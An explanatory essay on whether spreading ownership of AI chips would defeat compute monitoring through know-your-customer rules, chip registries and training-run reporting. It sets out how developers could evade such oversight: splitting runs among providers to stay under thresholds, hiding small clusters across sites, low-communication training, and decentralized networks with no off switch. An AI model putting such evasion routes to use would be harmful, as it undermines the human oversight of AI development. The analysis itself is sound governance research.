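# Decentralized Ownership of AI Compute and the Ability to Monitor It

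## What monitoring compute and decentralizing its ownership mean

Compute means both the processing capacity used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. Monitoring compute means tracking where large amounts of it are, who can use it and, in more ambitious versions, what they use it for. A government that can track the hardware may learn that someone is building a powerful model before the model is finished.

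Decentralizing ownership means spreading AI chips among more owners, such as smaller companies, universities, cooperatives and individuals. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs many of a neural network's arithmetic operations at once. The first ones in wide use were graphics processors (GPUs), and much of the hardware made since is still called by that name. The chips that matter for monitoring are the expensive ones used in data centers. Analysts usually state their capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which at its peak performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training.

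A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one task. A cluster usually occupies one building or campus, because its chips exchange data constantly and distance slows that exchange. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts any compute that works as a single system as one cluster, however far apart its parts are.

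A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a training run the cluster feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and nudges the parameters to make the next prediction better. The size of the run is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a common type of language model there is a simple approximation:

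training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training that model takes about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

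The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. At half of peak speed, one H100 would need about 42,000 hours for the run just described, so a thousand would finish in under two days.

The two methods use numbers that different people hold. The designers of a training run know the parameters and tokens, and the operators of the machines know the chips and hours. In a company that trains on its own cluster, these people are colleagues. But if a hundred owners supplied equal shares of those 42,000 chip-hours, each would log about 420, and none could work out the size of the whole run from its own log.

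### Why compute is easier to watch than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They present these four properties together as reasons to prefer compute over data and algorithms as a point of control. For the question of ownership, it helps to consider them separately, because they rest on different kinds of scarcity.

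Large AI data centers are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts. Buildings on that scale need permits, grid connections and cooling plant, and most are easy to spot in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Detection therefore depends on there being few such sites, regardless of who owns the machines inside. It is limited even now, because most large data centers hold mainly ordinary servers and satellite images do not show which jobs are running. A government needs the operator's cooperation to learn that. Sastry and colleagues also concede that training spread over many data centers, or over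 weaker chips, could undermine detection.

Excludability is the power to keep someone off the hardware. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a research paper can keep passing on copies, but a chip that is busy with one person's work is unavailable for another's, and whoever possesses it can cut its power or network connection. A student with one graphics card can shut others out as firmly as Amazon can. But the number of owners affects how easily a government can use this power to cut off a developer. The government only has to contact three companies if they own all the machines, whereas if ten thousand people own them, the developer only needs enough of those owners to agree to supply it.

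Quantifiability depends least on how widely compute is distributed. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and an H100 has the same specifications in a garage as in a data center. Calculating a national total is harder because it requires a complete set of counts, which is far easier to collect and check with five owners than with five thousand.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though Epoch AI's ownership figures also count AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Spreading ownership of the chips would not change how few places make them.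 But Sastry and colleagues also list cloud services as a concentrated part of the supply chain, and advocates of wider ownership want to make that part less concentrated.

### Owning, housing, operating and directing

People arguing about who "controls" compute often conflate four things: who owns the chips, which building and country they are in, who operates them, and who directs the training run. Operating the chips means keeping them running and being able to start, stop or disconnect them. Directing the training run means deciding what model the chips will train and on what data.

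One company can fill all of these roles. xAI came close before SpaceX acquired it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. More often, different parties fill the roles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of this compute. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which is a neocloud (one of the newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out their use). A register that listed only owners would therefore miss two of the three largest users among AI developers.

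Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, and SpaceX rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Ownership can also be shared, as with Meta's planned Hyperion data center, which outside investors will partly own. Epoch AI does not track where the chips in its ownership data are located, and American cloud companies fairly often build abroad.

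Some legal requirements already depend on more than who owns the compute. Under a US export rule of November 2026, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the need for a license can depend on who a data center's customers are.

Kryś and colleagues offer a grid for sorting training runs, by how many parties contribute compute and in how many places.

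| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | "?" | Decentralized (INTELLECT-1) |

In this usage, distributed training runs across physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator, while decentralized training runs on hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Policy writing tends to use the two terms interchangeably, which is a mistake because different people do each kind of training, for different reasons. A large company trains across several sites chiefly because one site cannot get enough electricity, whereas the groups behind decentralized training mostly want to break the dominance of such companies. Both use low-communication training, a technique that lets separate sites train one model while exchanging updates rarely or in compressed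 form.

The definition of decentralized training describes an aim more than a practice. By mid-2025 no training protocol was fully decentralized, and in slides presenting their work, Kryś and colleagues mark the absence of a coordinator as still "to be achieved". INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained on GPUs on several continents, but a startup called Prime Intellect organized the run, so a government worried about it would have known whom to contact.

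The question mark in the grid stands for many parties contributing compute in one place, which Kryś and colleagues treat as hypothetical. That may be true of training a model, but it is a common way to own hardware. Hosting companies rent floor space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, so a hundred owners can have machines in one hall. The hall is as visible from outside as any other of its size, and one operator controls the doors and the electricity, but that operator may not know what its customers' machines are computing.

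Some other arrangements do not fit the grid, because it does not separate owning chips from directing a run. A developer can direct one run on chips rented from four cloud companies, and a single cloud company can own the chips on which a thousand customers direct their own runs. Many owners may also never train anything together. For example, a university with a modest cluster and a startup with sixty-four chips might each run their own small jobs independently. Much of any real spread of ownership would probably look like this last case. Decentralized ownership therefore describes who holds the hardware, and decentralized training is one fairly demanding use the holders might make of it.

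### Three monitoring tools

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they require banks to establish who their clients are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out compute, mainly cloud providers. A provider would verify the identity of customers who buy more than a threshold amount, keep records, and report those who match a high-risk profile. It could also suspend a customer at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after the chip has shipped. Providers already hold much of the information because they bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. The rule applies to the operator of the compute and assumes that the operator and the customer are different parties, that the operator has the staff to verify identities, and that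 it sees enough of a job to tell that the job is large. An owner who trains on its own machines has no customer to identify, which is why Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should extend to the in-house compute of large technology companies. A customer can also hide the size of a job through compute structuring, which means splitting it among several providers so that each part stays under the threshold, unless the providers share information.

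Chip tracking monitors the hardware itself, mainly through a chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a high-end chip to a ledger that officials can audit, perhaps with the help of an identifier built into the chip. Location verification can supplement the ledger by checking where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to trusted servers or by sending an inspector. The duty to report falls first on the manufacturer and then on each later holder. The first entry should be dependable, since there are few manufacturers and Sastry and colleagues think they are unlikely to make unrecorded "ghost chips". Later entries depend on holders knowing about the duty and reporting sales truthfully. Sastry and colleagues also ask how far a registry could exempt small consumers. Officials would lose sight of little hardware under such an exemption as long as small consumers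 together hold little of it.

Whoever directs a training run is responsible for reporting it. The developer tells the government when a model's training compute passes a threshold, currently 10²⁵ FLOP for notifying the European Commission, or about 130 times the worked example above. This assumes that an identifiable party knows the total and expects consequences for not reporting it. That party can be harder to identify in joint projects. When a consortium has a model developed for it and puts the model on the market, the European Commission considers the responsible provider to be usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself, and decides case by case. If a run had no coordinator and no legal body behind it, it would be unclear who had to report.

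People who want to decentralize compute ownership hope to keep advanced AI from belonging to a handful of companies or governments. But KYC rules, chip tracking and training-run reporting were all designed for a world where a handful of companies hold most of the chips. If thousands of independent owners held the chips that five companies mostly hold today, could a government still use these tools to find out who was training what?

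## The case for spreading ownership of AI hardware

People who want AI hardware spread among more owners have different aims, only some of which require many owners. Some startups want strangers to pool their machines and jointly own the model they train. Some writers worry that ordinary people will lose economic and political influence as AI takes over more work. Legislators in several US states want to limit the government's power to restrict what people compute. Supporters of public compute want universities and smaller countries to have clusters they can rely on.

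### Power that follows the largest clusters

The startup Pluralis Research has published the fullest argument about power. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that only a handful of companies and states can afford to train a leading model, and that much other software will come to depend on the models they train. If most students learn with AI tutors built on two or three models, whoever trained those models influences how a generation thinks about, say, whether oligopolies are bad, and outsiders do not know what went into the training data. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) puts the premise more bluntly: "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier."

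A related argument is that people may lose bargaining power once AI does their work, because companies and governments will have less need to consider the interests of people whose work and taxes they no longer depend on. Kryś and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on this kind of disempowerment. They also cite Laine and Drago (2025) for the view that avoiding it requires spreading AI capabilities widely, which centralized providers cannot be relied on to do. Cheap models that people own collectively are one possible remedy.

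Long's design for such a model gives each contributor credentials in proportion to the compute they supply. Using the finished model requires these credentials, which holders can transfer to other users. Prime Intellect (2024) announced a similar plan to let anyone contribute compute, capital or code and share ownership of the resulting models. Its co-founder Vincent Weisser told Labenz in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI* that in an age of machine intelligence "you want to own a piece of a superintelligent system".

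Long thinks a pool of this kind could outgrow any company's cluster, provided it pays its contributors. Volunteers alone would not supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a project that borrowed idle computers to simulate proteins, peaked in 2020 at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second from more than two million devices. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could perform roughly 300 times as many. Bitcoin pays its miners, and Long estimates that they drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's H100s.

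The Bitcoin comparison is weaker evidence than Long suggests. Mining machines do one kind of calculation and cannot train a model, so the 17 gigawatts only show that financial rewards can attract hardware. Somebody would still have to buy the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that everyone outside the five largest owners held 29 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of them joined one pool, it would be about twice the average holding of the five. That would be formidable, but far from the advantage of "orders of magnitude" that Long expects. It would also require neoclouds, governments and rival companies to cooperate. Consumer graphics cards would add something, but Kryś and colleagues were still calling for an estimate of how much.

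Ownership of the resulting model could also remain concentrated. Long notes that big centralized clusters could join a decentralized run too, and accepts that larger contributors would have more influence. If every owner contributed all their compute, the five largest would own 71 percent of the model.

Owning a few chips gives someone very little say over the most advanced models. A university with 100 H100s has about one seventeen-thousandth of the capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead even if decentralized training improves, because those companies can adopt any method that helps their challengers, and because few others can afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of a top chip. But the university can run a model on its own machines that no supplier can withdraw or quietly change.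 That independence is worth having, though it is much less than a share of control over how AI develops. Owning a few chips also does little to address the worry about bargaining power, because if chips come to earn the income that wages used to, ordinary people's bargaining power will depend on how much of the total they own.

Middle-sized organizations are more likely to benefit. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect was training across scattered machines. He thought that if such models proved good and economically valuable, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" might become a new kind of competitor, which would disrupt AI policy that assumes a few very large developers.

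### Resilience and the missing off switch

The startup Nous Research wants to train AI models in a way that no one can easily interrupt. Its *Democratizing AI* calls the company's network, Psyche, "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant". A program on a public blockchain keeps the list of participating machines and determines which data each one trains on. When a machine stops responding, the others report it, the program removes it, and the remaining machines redo its share of the work. At set intervals, new machines can copy the current model and join, and owners can withdraw their machines for better-paid work.

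A company with several sites can protect itself against a fire or a power cut without sharing ownership. Spreading ownership among many parties also protects against a bankruptcy, a court order or a government seizing the machines. This works only if the owners keep their machines in different places, not in one rented hall, and have no organizer whom officials could pressure. Nous planned to start Psyche with a test network that machines needed permission to join, and to remove that control later.

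The same property makes a dangerous model hard to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of decentralized training. A model stays available as long as enough machines to hold it remain online, and owners who earn money from it have a reason to keep them there. Opponents could join the run and submit bad work until training failed. This might work while the network relies on spot checks and contributors lose a deposit only if they are caught. Better verification would protect the network from saboteurs, but it would also make an emergency shutdown harder. If the network could verify every contribution efficiently and almost perfectly, Long thinks the only option left might be to disrupt communications physically.

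Long still concludes that decentralization would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because it would weaken the race between companies and let the public see how models are made. The paper does not estimate the size of the risks on either side, so this conclusion is a judgment. It will appeal more to readers who fear an abusive owner than to those who fear a model that nobody can control.

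### Access and private data

Most universities have at best a few hundred GPUs for their entire faculty, as the policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Pooling those machines, or borrowing spare capacity from data centers, would let academics attempt larger experiments. Nous emphasizes the hardware that sits idle around the world. Owners might lend it cheaply if they could withdraw it at short notice.

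For smaller countries, the argument is partly about self-government. Long expects rising costs to leave them as consumers of models developed elsewhere, under rules their voters did not choose. A country that contributed compute to a shared model could own part of it without paying for a complete training cluster. But if ownership is proportional to compute, a country that supplies 1 percent of the compute owns 1 percent of the model, and it might have more influence over a smaller model that it trained alone.

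Advocates of public compute prefer a more conventional solution, in which a government buys or borrows capacity and allocates it to researchers. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, works roughly this way, with machines and credits from federal agencies and companies. This kind of program gives many researchers access to compute but adds perhaps one new owner. A researcher who needs 500 chips for a month mostly cares whether they are available and affordable, not who owns them. National clusters spread ownership among countries, which may matter a great deal to a government that fears losing access to American clouds, but one institution may still own all the large machines in that country.

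The argument from private data depends more on where the hardware is. Kryś and colleagues observe that current models learn mainly from public information, while far more data is private, including conversations, car telemetry and camera recordings. Its owners hesitate to give it to AI developers. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training may have a real advantage here. If training runs on machines at each owner's site, the records stay there and only updates to the model leave. Data would not have to cross a border either, which could make international projects easier.

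A hospital could get this benefit from a rented machine in its own building if it trusted the machine. It could also use a central coordinator, since federated learning, the established method for training on private data, normally uses a central server to combine the updates.

Private data is also hard to reconcile with another benefit that Long claims. In Long's account, users can check a decentralized model for hidden flaws or deliberate tampering because everyone knows the data and methods behind it. But nobody outside the hospital can inspect records that never leave it. Even publishing all the data and methods would not show whether every contributor had followed them. Nous describes practical verification as an open problem. Two identical chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the network has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker could hide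 tampering within that tolerance.

### Open weights and guaranteed access

A company can publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The developer then loses control over how people use the model, even if ownership of the chips stays the same. If the goal is to prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI, open weights seem to achieve much of it at far lower cost than spreading ownership of chips.

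Long replies that companies release weights as a marketing strategy while they are behind, and will stop once they need to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. On this view, the public needs a way to fund its own models. But credentials have value only if nobody can copy the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere, so Long's design must prevent any participant from ever extracting the full weights. A Pluralis-style model would therefore be closed despite having many owners, whereas Nous wants to give its models away.

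Open weights also leave people dependent on whoever owns the machines that run them. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large open model at scale still takes specialized hardware, usually in centralized clusters that most people cannot afford. A legal guarantee of access to those clusters would help, and for a university it might be as good as ownership. People who fear the government issuing the guarantee, or expect a future government to revoke it, have a better reason to own hardware.

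The startups seem to have moved toward openness and use. Nous Research now describes its mission as open access to intelligence, with powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few". *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a shift "from provability to performance" after the company's first large run. In a later announcement that it had raised $130 million, Prime Intellect offers companies their own models and training systems, promises "ever-larger compute clusters", and does not mention collective ownership. These are fundraising and marketing texts, so they are weak evidence of what the founders believe, but they do suggest that paying customers would rather own a model than a share in a global pool of chips.

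### The right to compute

Supporters of "right to compute" laws base their case on the freedom of people who already have a computer. Montana passed the first such law in 2025. Pluribus News' *Montana Emerges as Tech Policy Leader* reported that the law built on a 2023 state law protecting cryptocurrency mining. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local governments restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It defines these resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and networks. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and not achievable by less restrictive means. Examples in the act include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centers.

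The act does not override federal law, so it could not block a national chip registry. Its effect on a state registry is less clear. The act covers any "condition" or "permit" that restricts ordinary use. Registering a chip does not in itself stop anyone from using it, but a rule against running unregistered chips would probably be covered.

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault object to any system in which people need permission to compute, and imagine a family whose home server is too powerful to run without official approval. They also warn that limits on private hardware could force people to rely entirely on centralized cloud companies. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* stresses that right-to-compute laws shift the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

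No rule now in force comes close to affecting that family. One H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 640 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Barkley and Chinault concede that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at only the largest developers, but they object to the precedent.

These laws also do nothing to spread ownership. A company with a million chips owns them privately and can invoke the Montana act as readily as a hobbyist can. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* remarks that the laws have arrived at a convenient time for corporations racing to build data centers. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop* reports that the New Hampshire House approved a right-to-compute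 bill in the same week that it killed proposed safeguards on data centers and AI. The right-to-compute bill later went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

### Monitoring as a means of control

Ball gives a better reason to worry about the family's server. The price of compute falls quickly, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller developers over time. Legislators could raise the threshold to spare them, but developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, so a higher threshold could miss capable models. Ball's example is GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters when it came out in 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Models that reason at length before answering further weaken the link between training compute and ability, since some of their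 ability comes from compute used after training.

Ball adds that evaders can use a threshold for know-your-customer checks to work out exactly how small to make each piece of a training run, and that three or four pieces might be enough. Ball doubts that training will ever spread over millions of home computers, and accepts that thresholds are a reasonable way to identify what the four largest companies will train in the next couple of years. For a more durable policy, Ball thinks officials should start by assuming that they do not control AI. Otherwise they risk something like the war on drugs, driving development out of sight and ending up with less control than before.

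A threshold based on cost solves part of this problem. The final version of SB 1047 combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, so the amount of compute needed to meet the threshold would rise as compute became cheaper. It would still miss small models that match the large models of two years earlier. A government that wants early notice of the most capable new systems can accept that gap, because the leading developers still need enormous numbers of chips. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous, cheaper training will eventually bring that capability below any threshold. Neither case is an argument for having more owners, and Ball does not call for them.

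In *Rethinking AI Governance*, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a collection of uses of ordinary computing, which depends on devices, networks, data and software all over the world. To govern it, a state would have to control chip production, cloud services, data and software distribution. Mueller expects proposals on that scale either to fail or to require "extraordinary centralizations of power that could backfire on their proponents", which would harm free expression and competition.

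Mueller's description currently overstates what compute monitoring involves, since a government can count the chips in large data centers without monitoring anyone's laptop. But Toth and Oprisa want consumer graphics cards to contribute to training, with each machine working on one block of a model. If methods like theirs succeeded at scale, complete monitoring would have to include gaming computers, and Mueller's description would be much more accurate. As ownership of AI hardware spreads, a government has to watch more people to get the same information.

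The fear that a register would be used for control has some basis in the proposals themselves. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes a system that tracks who owns advanced chips, where they are and what they are used for, and that requires anyone using large numbers of them to prove that their models meet safety standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, several of which combine these functions. One design would give each chip a usage allowance that runs down as it computes, so whoever issued the allowances could ration computing as well as measure it. Another would halt a chip automatically at a set number of operations.

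Those designs do not exist yet. Ansari cites estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four years. Billing records and electricity meters, which officials could use now, provide some information about large computing jobs without giving anyone the power to shut down chips. A register can also be kept separate from that power, with legal and technical limits on its keeper, though a future government could remove the legal limits.

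Even without a register of chip owners, a government can already control people's access by pressuring a few cloud companies to cut someone off. People who fear private concentration also have a reason to want some record of ownership. Epoch AI's ownership figures are only estimates, and without reliable figures nobody could tell whether a policy of spreading the chips was working. A public register limited to very large holders would provide most of that information without including families with home servers.

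## Two views on whether small owners would escape monitoring

A register limited to very large holders would give a government enough information only if the owners it leaves out could do little with their chips. Kryś and colleagues doubt this and think scattered hardware could undermine oversight, as do researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Lennart Heim, co-author of the know-your-customer proposal for compute providers, and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, think the hardware that matters will stay with a few companies, however many sites those companies use.

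Both sides start from much the same data. Heim and MIRI's Robi Rahman are both co-authors of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters. The two sides disagree about how well today's market predicts the future. MIRI also wants to catch much smaller training runs than current laws on advanced AI cover.

### How dispersal could defeat oversight

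Some worry that small owners would escape monitoring because governments would have so many owners to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Governments would have to locate the chips that people already own as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so growth in the total would not make the missing chips matter less.

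Simple arithmetic supports them, because a registry that was 99 percent complete could still miss enough hardware for a large training run. One percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours in a single cluster at half of peak speed. The chips would be much slower if they were spread among thousands of owners, and somebody would have to persuade those owners to cooperate.

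Many of the missing holdings might be too small to notice. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Satellite images and electricity records would not reliably reveal a cluster of that size. The limit would also have to shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop below one H100 within three years to give the same protection.

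If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, so their treaty restricts research into better algorithms instead. A government needs such a drastic remedy only if it wants to stop everyone from acquiring a fixed level of capability, not if it mainly wants to know what the leading developers are doing.

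Compute structuring makes small holdings more useful to someone avoiding the rules. When a run is split among cloud providers, its parts still have to exchange updates. Kryś and colleagues think the providers might spot this if they compared records of how much data their customers' machines send and where. But low-communication training reduces that traffic, and they think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to keep up. They are unsure how many developers would try structuring.

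A developer can also divide its hardware into small clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a wealthy developer who keeps every cluster below the size at which MIRI's treaty would require registration. The treaty forbids this, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who found one small cluster might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger one.

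Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, but that doing so would be expensive. In the model, hardware for a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than a hundred times as much as hardware for a run at the EU's 10²⁵, although the run is only ten times larger. Costs rise steeply for the largest runs because each additional site makes the others less efficient. Rahman's estimates for these runs are also the least certain, because they extrapolate from much smaller experiments. The model also assumes that a treaty has slowed everyone else down, so it allows about two years for a run, which in today's market would be obsolete before it finished.

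Finally, Kryś and colleagues, like Long, worry that a decentralized network would have no off switch. A government can still find and disconnect the large clusters that serve a published model to many people, but it would have nobody to contact about a network with no central operator. Because running a model takes far less hardware than training it, small owners could make a published model almost impossible to withdraw long before they could train one as large.

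MIRI's researchers think monitoring could still work. Scattering a training run wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips, sites and technicians, each of which adds a chance of discovery. Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and expects the combination to work better against private groups than against states. MIRI has also added a memory limit to its proposed definition of a registrable cluster, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI first estimated that this limit would force an evader to operate about five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. Rahman's later MIRI paper gives the same estimate for sites, but a cost increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

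In all of Rahman's scenarios, one developer owns the machines and hides them in many places. If hundreds of independent people owned them instead, no single buyer would leave a suspicious trail of purchases, and each owner could look after their own hardware. But the organizers would have to recruit those people, and hundreds of strangers rarely keep a secret. The startups that train models this way advertise for contributors. A government would probably find it easy to learn that such a training run existed, but it might find it much harder to decide who was responsible or to stop the run.

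### Why the owners that matter may stay few

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports Heim and Pilz's argument that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even if the work is spread across several locations. They argue that a government could follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Companies that rent out hardware know who their large customers are because they record how heavily each customer uses it and how much data moves over their networks. If these companies shared that information under a government program, they could also catch a customer who split a training run among them.

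Capital cost is the main reason to expect the list to stay short. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in the leading cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion, and that the cost of leading clusters had roughly doubled every year since 2019. Spending has continued to rise. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 20,000 of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered. Small owners would together have to add that many every three months to match that one company's spending.

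Large companies can also spread their hardware out more efficiently than small owners can. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI nonetheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough electricity, since one site is simpler to build and run. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost small owners who rely on ordinary internet connections roughly three times as much as it would in a single cluster.

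Small owners also can't keep a better method to themselves, as Kryś and colleagues concede. Large companies invented some of the low-communication techniques that small owners rely on. Google DeepMind and Meta have published important research on training over slow connections, partly because it helps them reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing about the present frontier, but parts of it are dated. They point out that connecting many small sites would require large, visible fiber projects, but low-communication training is meant to remove that need. Transformer itself warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, requires fewer exchanges between chips than training on text does. Developers now rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning, and a network of small owners could generate many of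 the practice attempts without special cables.

A deeper problem with using this argument to defend spreading ownership is that Heim and Pilz think monitoring will remain manageable because ownership will remain concentrated. They are answering the worry that one company might use many buildings, and they do not claim that a government could monitor thousands of important owners. A policy that created thousands of important owners would eliminate the short list of owners their argument depends on. Costs probably rule out that many owners at the frontier, and officials could still manage the list if a policy raised the number of major owners from five to fifty.

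### Who owns AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the world's stock at 15.7 million, which is now too low. That figure is close to the 16 million or so sold by the end of September. Chips take weeks or months to install, so only about 12 to 16 million were probably running at the end of the year.

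The total for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Emberson finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while Li gives 2.6 times for the most recent year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Applied to 20 million, these rates suggest a stock of roughly 50 to 65 million by the end of 2026.

A separate count gives a similar result. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large data centers, finished or under construction, by July 2026. Together they had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million, somewhat above the 35 to 40 million that the growth rates give for July. The comparison is rough because some of the sites were unfinished.

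Ownership figures are available only up to the end of 2025. The table's totals for the five largest owners and for everyone else are Epoch AI's percentages multiplied by the 20 million chips sold.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | about 20 million | 100% |
| Five largest owners together | about 14 million | 71% |
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
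| Meta | 2.3 million | just over 10% |
| Everyone outside the five | about 6 million | 29% |
| Colossus 1 and 2 (xAI) | about 550,000 | just under 3% |
| Project Rainier (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | about 500,000 | 2.5% |

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned the remaining 7 million or so of the five companies' chips. Google owned the most because, as Epoch AI notes, it designs its own chips as well as buying Nvidia's. The largest sites are also growing quickly. xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026.

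Hardware is far more concentrated by owner than by building. Five companies hold 71 percent of it, while more than 60 of the largest sites hold 27 percent. Epoch AI's list of sites is incomplete, so some of the remaining hardware must be in big data centers it has not recorded. Even so, a government that relied on satellite images would miss much of what it could learn by asking five companies for their records. This supports Heim and Pilz, but it also means that spreading ownership would weaken the government's best source of information.

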